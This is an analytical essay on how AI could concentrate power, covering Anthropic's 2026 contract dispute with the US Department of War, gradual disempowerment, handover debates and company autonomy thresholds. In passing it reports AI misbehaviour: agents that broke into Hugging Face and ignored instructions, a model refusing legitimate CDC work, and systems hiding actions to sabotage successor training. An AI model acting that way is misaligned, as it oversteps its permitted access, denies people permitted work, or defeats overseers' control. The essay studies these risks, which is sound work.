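The essay is more specific about the danger than about what should restrain companies such as OpenAI. Ball quotes James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can hold back power. The same doubt applies to a model specification, because the company can rewrite it, unless someone outside the company can see the change and has the means to object.

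### A 23% estimate and its conditions

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter by the LessWrong user nonplus, gives the most explicit numbers. It estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

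The overall probability is the 23% multiplied by the chance that both conditions hold. The table shows the result for several combinations, in which only the 23% comes from the post.

| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, given superintelligence | Both conditions hold and fewer than 25 people take control |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 90% | 80% | 17% |
| 80% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% |

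A reader who accepts the roughly even chance of an AI takeover that Christiano and Wiblin report, and who expects developers to build AI as fast as they can, should choose a low figure for the second column. The products in the last column leave out cases in which a small group gains control with AI short of superintelligence or with systems that are only partly aligned. Each product is therefore a minimum if the 23% is right.

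The LessWrong post *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* also points out that solving alignment would not remove the danger from powerful people. It identifies only three groups that do most of the research on this problem, and its author belongs to one of them.

More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only an AI company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total.

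The two largest routes are an autocrat winning the AI race and an alliance between a president and a company, and neither closely resembles a boss secretly reprogramming an army. The autocrat already holds power at home and doesn't need a coup. Safeguards inside American companies wouldn't stop him, and could make his route slightly more likely if they slowed those companies down. The alliance is a different problem, because the coups report relies partly on contracts in which companies and governments restrain each other, and those contracts don't protect anyone else if both sides want the same thing.

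The estimates combine the author's gut feeling with a simple model, and the model's inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses helps readers see where they disagree, but it doesn't add evidence, and small errors can multiply. If a route needs three steps and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the route has a 12.5% chance. At 40% per step, the chance falls to about 6%, and at 60% it rises to about 22%. The author says the ranges are wide.

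There are also few independent views to compare these estimates with. Forethought published both the coups report and the 23% estimate, Hadshar works there, and Stead and Hobbs thank her for comments on their framework. Saeri and colleagues surveyed a broader group of experts, but the experts' 18% estimate for power centralisation covers only the years to 2030 and doesn't address who ends up in control. The 23% estimate is best used to compare routes within the post, and even the order of those routes could change if a few guesses were different.

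### Whether a state could stop a company

The share for company leaders is low mainly because, as nonplus argues, the company's home government could notice the growing threat and act against it. Anthropic's compliance with the government's order in June 2026 supports this argument for today's companies.

Cotra thinks the argument could fail if AI progress becomes very fast. People already need AI to find the software flaws that other AI can exploit, and she expects that police forces and armies will come to depend on it in the same way. If one company's systems became far stronger than everyone else's, the state would have to rely on that company for protection against the company's own AI. If those systems answered to the chief executive, the government would in effect be employing double agents. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons.

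Her scenario depends on a lead that grows faster than officials can react. A government that learned about the lead early could cut off the company's electricity or arrest its managers. Officials' knowledge therefore matters as much as their authority, and they may know little about models the company never releases.

Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would check that they do both. The first rule would reduce exclusive access, but it would also put the most dangerous cyber models on the market unless it made exceptions. She also considers keeping several companies level with one another, but points out that a close race leaves each less time for safety.

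A reader posting as Linch replied that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Officials would then control model releases and much of what developers train models to value. The chief executive would no longer be a danger, but the head of government would gain the exclusive access that the coups report warns about.

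## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War

A government can decide what an AI company's models may do without nationalising the company, by demanding contract terms and shutting the company out if it refuses them. In early 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The department then declared the company a risk to its supply chain.

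### From contract to ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of these events and sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

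Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, so it had to trust the department to keep to the contract. It can't see the department's prompts, and it can't alter or switch off a model once the department has it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use". Meanwhile Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email.

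When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that the company is a danger to national security and using the Act implies that it is essential to it. Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

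Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that he had no legal authority for such a broad ban. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Also on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said the two sides were "very close".

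### Two courts, two answers

On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the department's actions under two statutes, each in a different court. The statutes define a supply chain risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit (appeals court in Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
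| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the department, by two votes to one |
| Reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stays in force |

In the California case, the government justified its measures with a four-page memorandum by Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech, though she accepted that the department could choose its AI suppliers.

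The appeals court asked a narrower question, whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted the department's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It held that Anthropic's intentions didn't matter under this statute. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute required malice.

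Some of the evidence for that fear was weak. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin describes such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version for national security work. Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work, but it is little evidence of how the military version would behave in combat.

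On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

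The department hasn't waited for the outcome. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael said on television on 20 November that the company was still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he describes go well beyond the only two that Lin says Anthropic still insisted on.

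### What other developers accepted

OpenAI's agreement with the department looks similar to what Anthropic wanted. OpenAI says its contracts prohibit using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns and would never have a veto over the department.

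The difference may lie in who interprets the words. If the department decides what counts as mass surveillance, a ban on it may rule out little that officials consider lawful, but if the company decides, the ban gives it a veto. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor that had just taken over his company's business.

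The department also chose Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok for its platform. Hegseth's January order suggests that both companies accepted "any lawful use", but the order was addressed to officials and doesn't prove what either company's contract contains.

### Fewer people who can refuse

The two disputed uses matter for power centralisation because both would let a state use machines for work that now requires many people. If an analyst can read everything that 50 people write in a day, a government would need 20,000 analysts to read all the messages in a city of one million, and any of them could leak the programme or ignore what they found. If a model did the reading and flagged one resident in 10,000, two analysts could review the 100 names. At 3,000 tokens per resident, the model would read three billion tokens a day, which would cost $24,000 at the price of Mythos 5.2 and far less with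 a cheaper model.

Many of the 100 names would probably be wrong. Errors are a serious problem for a police force that wants to catch criminals, but less of a problem for a government that wants people to be afraid of what they write.

Automating weapons also reduces the number of people who can refuse to carry out an attack. A remotely piloted drone needs fewer soldiers than a patrol does, but its pilot can still refuse to fire on a crowd. If one officer approves the attacks of twenty drones, only one person can refuse instead of twenty. A fully autonomous weapon removes that officer too. People would still have to fuel and repair the machines, so a government would still need some human cooperation. But a mechanic who doesn't know the target has less reason to refuse than a pilot who can see it.

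Once software replaces these people, the company that trains the model holds much of the remaining opportunity to refuse. Anthropic tried to use that opportunity by setting its two limits. The coups report examines how a leader might use such weapons to seize control of a state, but the weapons could also make an established government much harder to resist.

### The case for each side

The government's main argument is that Anthropic's unelected managers should not set limits on the armed forces, which answer to an elected president and to laws made by Congress. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. If every supplier could add its own limits, what American forces were allowed to do would depend partly on whose software they had bought.

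Michael also argues that an officer under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. He says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage limits, but this only partly answers Michael, because someone has to grant exceptions to a limit. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the ruling neglects the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

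These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, but they don't justify Hegseth's attempt to stop defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic's first argument is about reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Developers know a lot about how their models fail, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face show that a capable system may ignore its instructions. But this argument would no longer apply if models became reliable enough, and the department tests each new model itself before using it.

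The second argument concerns civil liberties and doesn't depend on errors. Amodei told the department that AI makes new kinds of domestic surveillance possible and that current law is unprepared for them. An agency may lawfully hold travel records, phone records and public posts that nobody has time to combine. A model could combine them for everyone in the country, which would be lawful even though legislators never considered it. This is a strong reason to change the law but a weaker reason to let a company set the limit, because Anthropic has no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should accept. The company could reply that it was deciding only what it would sell.

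### A veto and a check

Anthropic had some power over the department. In March Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. A sole supplier that refuses can affect every unit that relies on its model, rather than taking one person out of an operation as a soldier does by refusing an order. But the department gave itself six months to replace Claude, so this power lasted only until rivals were ready.

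For the same reason, the refusal was a weak check on the government. It kept Claude out of two kinds of work but couldn't stop the department from looking for another model to do that work. Refusal would be far more effective if every leading developer joined in, but then a few companies really would hold the veto that Hegseth complained of. If the government could override them all, their refusal would no longer constrain it, just as automation was reducing the number of soldiers and analysts whose consent it needed.

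People outside the negotiations still tried to influence the result. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and so did retired senior officers. AI companies that automated most of their research would have fewer employees who could intervene in this way.

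The case is evidence that a government may use economic pressure to remove a supplier's limits on military AI, and that a court may allow it. The two sides were arguing about what a contract should permit, so the dispute isn't evidence that officials planned either of the uses Anthropic refused, let alone that anyone planned to seize power. The case is also little help in predicting how a weaker company would respond to the same pressure. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

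### Ways out

Congress could limit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance by law. This would answer the government's main objection, since elected representatives would decide, and the limits would apply whichever supplier the department used. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. But Congress may act too slowly, and a president whose party controls Congress could block the limits or obtain wider permissions. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then cover anything the new law allowed.

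Courts can protect a company from punishment for refusing, as Lin's ruling did, but that ruling came six months after the ban. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war. Courts can also act only when someone brings a case, and people under secret surveillance seldom know they have grounds to sue.

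Developers could instead train models to refuse unlawful orders, as the coups report recommends. An automated army could then still refuse some of the orders that human soldiers would have refused, even on a classified network that the developer can't see. This training is also compatible in principle with the department's demand, which covered only lawful uses. But a model would have to judge legality from what its operators chose to tell it, and a mistaken refusal in combat could get people killed.

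The September ruling adds a legal obstacle. According to Mondaq, the majority concluded that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. By that reasoning, the department might be able to exclude a developer because its model would refuse an illegal order, if officials considered the refusals too unpredictable.

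## Losing influence without a seizure of power: the gradual disempowerment argument

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it in their January 2025 paper, leaves people unable to steer the economy, the state or their own culture, even though every AI system does what its owner asks, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Nobody has to want this result, whereas officials and managers in the dispute over Claude each knew what they wanted. There may not even be a small group making the decisions, as there is in Hadshar's example of centralisation without a coup.

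### Why institutions have served people

People influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also influence institutions without trying to, because institutions need their work. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to build schools even if parents don't demand them. A ruler who recruits soldiers from the public has to worry about what they will be willing to do to the public. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on human work may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

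History supports a weaker version of this claim. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive as they relied more on their citizens' taxes and military service. But slave economies relied on the labour of people who had no rights, and that reliance gave owners at most a reason to keep their workers alive. People have also needed the freedom to withhold their work in order to gain influence, and AI would make withholding it less effective.

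### The economy and culture

Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Because people do most of the work and buy most of what is produced, companies can survive only by making things people want. If AI did the work, most of the income would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would make what those owners wanted or what other automated companies needed.

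Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies in this direction, since rivals who check less move faster. Employers also pay social contributions and a minimum wage for people, but not for software. Expectations about AI add to the pressure. For example, a student who thinks AI will soon handle all translation has little reason to train as a translator, and the resulting shortage gives companies another reason to use AI.

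Wages may give little warning of disempowerment. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. They rise because the people who can do the remaining tasks are scarce and valuable. A decade of rising pay would therefore be compatible with the argument, which makes it difficult to test the argument in time.

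The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably meet their basic needs, for example because automated companies outbid them for land and energy. The second outcome is much more speculative because governments would have to let it happen.

According to the argument about culture, ideas have until now needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and summarised most of what people read, a harmful idea could persist with few human believers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing entered the training data of later models, and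 other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the harm was small. The example is also weak evidence that a culture could do without people, because Sydney spread through people's fascination with it.

### A state with a new source of revenue

Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 10% from AI firms. Twenty years later it gets 20% from wages and 60% from AI firms, with the rest coming from other taxes. In both periods, five AI firms pay equal amounts. The table shows how much revenue the government would lose in three situations.

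| Event | Loss at the start | Loss twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| A strike cuts taxable wages by a tenth | 6% | 2% |
| AI firms' taxable profits fall by a tenth | 1% | 6% |
| One of the five AI firms moves abroad | 2% | 12% |

Her spending decisions change too. A training programme that costs 2% of revenue and raises taxable wages by 5% would at first bring in 3%, so it would pay for itself. The same programme twenty years later would bring in 1% and lose money. A power station for data centres that costs the same and raises AI profits by 5% would bring in 0.5% at first and 3% twenty years later. If nurses want training and the AI firms want electricity, she now has a financial reason to favour the firms.

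Nobody has to become poorer for this to happen. If total revenue tripled over the twenty years, taxes on wages would bring in the same amount as before, and the nurses would have lost bargaining power but no income.

The minister still has to listen to nurses because she must win elections, and they have many more votes than the five firms do. But her financial reason to listen to them is now much weaker. If AI also replaced most of the police and the civil service, she would need their cooperation less too.

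Who gains power depends on who directs the firms. If their owners do, power has moved to a few people. But in *The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture published in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball of OpenAI describes a company that does almost everything without human labour and whose managers only slow it down. Competition would give the owners a strong incentive to give up control, and the market might come to serve machines as much as people.

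Norway is a counterexample to the coups report's comparison with oil states, which Kulveit and colleagues also make. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests strong institutions can survive a change in where government revenue comes from. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, police and defend the country, so we can't infer from its experience what happens when a government no longer needs workers either.

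### How one loss leads to another

Voters might use the state to repair the economy by taxing the AI firms and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden onto the state. In the invented country, a nurse who once helped fund the government would now depend on it for money. A minister who could stop her payments if she joined a protest would have power over her that he lacked when her taxes funded the government. Similarly, a government that could protect people from manipulative AI content could also decide what they may read.

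Losses can also spread through lobbying. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes, and AI firms could do the same to weaken rules that keep people in jobs. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the connections between the economy, culture and the state don't inherently favour human interests. That is right, but it doesn't show that these connections will make things worse overall. Anti-smoking campaigners, for example, eventually used the same connections to change the law.

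In Chin's 2025 pathway model, gradual loss of control is also unintentional and caused by many actors. Much of the remedy comes late in the process, when governments would manage AI's integration into society and make sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning implies that a government could meet everyone's needs and still leave people without influence.

### The evidence of 2026

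The United Nations' scientific panel on AI reported in July that in 2025 the United States hosted 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10% (The Indian Express, *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*). Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel, summed up this part of its findings as "the power is concentrating" (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

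These shares are evidence of centralised power between countries, because a government can control who uses machines on its territory. They are weaker evidence about power within a country, because they measure where the machines are rather than who owns or rents them. They also leave out smaller and secret clusters. The panel's count of notable AI models is less concentrated, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else in 2025. China produced about a third of the models with 15% of the computing power.

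Helping other countries adopt AI may not reduce the concentration. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the wider adoption the UN panel recommends would rely on investment and equipment from the same few companies. A country could gain better clinics this way but also become more dependent on a foreign supplier.

Company revenue mainly measures market size. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) both rely on unnamed sources. Even if both figures are right, the two companies' combined revenue equals less than 0.5% of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. No large government is close to depending on AI developers for most of its income.

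Two surveys of AI adoption give evidence of a growing market, but neither measures whether people have lost control of decisions. The share of American firms that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That figure counts a firm that uses AI to draft emails the same as one that has replaced its accountants. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%.

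Evidence on young workers' employment is closer to the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If employers have stopped hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work, fewer people will gain the experience that makes them hard to replace. But the gap hasn't become a general loss of jobs, and other changes in hiring may explain part of it. The gap may be evidence that these young workers have lost bargaining power, but it doesn't show who has gained any.

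The argument about personal agents is directly about power, though so far it is mostly a forecast. Max von Thun, in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, points out that people can switch chatbots easily but would find it much harder to leave an agent that knows their preferences and works through their bank, calendar and email accounts. Google, Meta and Microsoft already bundle agents with products that people use every day. A company whose agent chose the shops for millions of households could charge those shops high commissions, and the households might never learn why the agent chose one shop over another. Boycotts would also work only if people's agents carried them out.

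Von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He concedes that the market for agents is still competitive. He mainly proposes rules that let people switch easily between agents, a ban on companies favouring their own agents, and a duty for agents to act in their users' interests. These would be easier to introduce now than after one or two companies dominated the market. Measuring how many people switch agents each year would test his forecast better than measuring how many people use an agent.

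### Handing over control deliberately

Some people think humans should eventually let AI govern if it can do so well enough. Critics call this view handoverism. Scott Alexander distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans even at humans' expense, in *Against Against Handover* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Handoverists put human interests first and think aligned AI in control might serve those interests better than human rulers do, which Alexander finds plausible.

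Alexander starts from a concern in the coups report about who would command an army of machines. A president who commands it alone can seize power, and one who needs the agreement of the speaker and the military chiefs can seize power together with them. Alexander therefore suggests soldiers loyal to democracy itself, and he accepts that this is already a form of handover. He then considers an AI that runs for president, and a parliament in which each citizen has an AI representative that votes as she would if she had more time and knowledge.

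Alexander presents the democratic soldiers as the weakest of his proposals, but they may be the hardest to reverse. A citizen can overrule her AI representative, and voters can remove an AI president if elections continue. Nobody could overrule the soldiers on what counts as democratic, because anyone who could would also be able to use them for a coup. The coups report recommends an army that only refuses illegal orders. This would give AI less power, since such an army could block a ruler without ruling. All of these proposals assume that someone has solved alignment.

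The idea became a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. An old company slide had described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also cited past remarks by Amodei, including one that people would really want to turn safety-critical decisions over to AI. Supporters compare handing over such decisions to using self-driving cars, where refusing to let the safer driver take over would lead to avoidable deaths.

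*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called the suggestion that he wants people to surrender their free will "absurd". He distinguishes AI that does a task, such as designing a drug, from AI that governs, which he considers a terrible idea even if it would govern more efficiently. thezvi found this consistent with Amodei's other public statements and doubts that the slide, which dates from 2023, had full company approval. The evidence that Amodei is a handoverist is therefore thin. But his distinction between tasks and governing is sometimes hard to apply. In a 2024 essay he mentioned a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

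Several other prominent people in AI reject handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", though he also thinks a better outcome probably requires the whole industry to change course, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he wants people to have agency over the future. Jan Leike of Anthropic has disavowed the idea, so the disagreement isn't simply between Anthropic and its rivals. Ball also strongly rejects it, and says some people welcome the end of human primacy while others dislike it but consider it inevitable.

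Commercial interests make these statements harder to interpret. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei described some of his rivals' talk of human agency as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they keep releasing products that automate more work. The same complaint applies to Anthropic. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such AI at all. That objection also applies to Altman and Wang, since all three companies went ahead without such a decision.

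The handoverists' best reply is that nobody has described a stable alternative. thezvi, who doesn't welcome handover, thinks every alternative except not building superintelligence either involves something worse or would collapse. Ball concedes that it is hard to describe how humans would keep control alongside far more capable machines. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests using trusted AI to monitor other AI and keep any misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. But this would require a limit on the pace of progress, and thezvi writes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

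Other proposals try to avoid the choice or postpone it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that humanity build other kinds of AI instead of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A delay would give people time to design institutions, but they would still face the same choice when it ended.

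The lack of a stable alternative is a reason to look harder for one or to slow down, rather than to hand over control, because nobody has shown that handover is stable either. An AI government might drift from its original values, split into rival factions or turn out to have been misaligned from the start, and people would no longer have the means to correct it.

### Slow adoption, voters and competition

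Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists sceptical of AI hype, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to change the economy. Companies can install software quickly but need much longer to reorganise their work around it and to satisfy regulators and insurers. The adoption figures give this some support. If the share of American firms using AI grew by four percentage points every eight months, it would take almost ten more years to rise from 22% to 80%, and many of those firms would still be using AI only for minor tasks.

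Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on a sudden leap in capability. Slower change matters because it gives people more time to notice what they are losing and respond. The deeper disagreement is about where the process ends, since people will keep their bargaining power indefinitely if they remain better than AI at enough valuable work. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic can't create superintelligent AI. Even if he is right, AI that can replace most workers at a lower cost might be enough to weaken their bargaining power. Nobody has built such AI yet, and Kulveit and colleagues assume it will arrive rather than argue for it at length.

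*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual accounts make a related assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But mass unemployment could shrink the market for many of the companies that buy AI, and angry voters could block new data centres. Either would slow the AI progress that caused it, unless automated companies could prosper by trading with one another.

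A stronger objection is that voters have the power to redistribute. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments treat many of them generously, partly because they vote, so depending on the state doesn't make a group powerless. But pensioners live among workers who support the system because they expect to retire one day. A country where almost nobody worked would not have a majority of such workers.

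Voters could also demand shares in AI companies instead of benefits, so that their income didn't depend on a minister's goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's warning that ownership may not be enough, since England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its wealth. But the aristocrats stayed rich for a long time and had no say in the new industries. Voting shares would be better protection, especially if people received them while governments still needed their taxes and labour.

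Competition between AI developers limits the power of any one company, because a company with rivals finds it harder to charge what it likes or to hold a capability that nobody else has. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition also forces companies to replace people with AI. Even if ten rival developers offered low prices and a real choice of agents, every customer could still have the same reason to replace its staff. Competition between countries has a similar effect. A government that required human managers in every company might lose industry to one that didn't, so Kulveit and colleagues think such limits would need international agreement and would probably only delay the loss of human influence.

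## Company thresholds and laws on AI acting without supervision

There is no international agreement to limit how far AI may replace people by keeping human managers in every company. Existing rules deal mostly with a narrower danger, that an AI system causes a disaster while nobody is supervising it. AI companies wrote the first of these rules as voluntary safety frameworks, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This made it easy for legislators to overlook dangers that the companies had left out.

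### What the companies count as dangerous autonomy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026 version) has two thresholds that concern autonomy. The first covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A system reaches it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can pursue goals and hide what it is doing well enough to make serious sabotage plausible. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a system could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

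The second threshold covers automated research. It applies to AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". The fields include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research. It will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

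- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress runs at double the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend points to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain.

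METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, just below the doubling that Anthropic's policy sets as its threshold. But the policy measures against the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, and METR suspects that its own baseline was an unusually slow period. Anthropic chooses the baseline, which could decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

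In the July version, Anthropic also clarified that it wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown in research. For example, if a company's research would have slowed to 40% of its old pace without AI, and AI brings it back to 100%, the research is two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but overall progress hasn't accelerated. This rule makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But the threshold is a poor measure of how much a company depends on AI or how few people still understand its research, and those matter more for who holds power.

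The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, one of OpenAI's two frameworks, tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. For self-improvement, a model reaches the "High" level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the "Critical" level if it can fully automate research. The framework lists long-range autonomy and self-replication only as topics for study and sets no thresholds for them. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting this framework.

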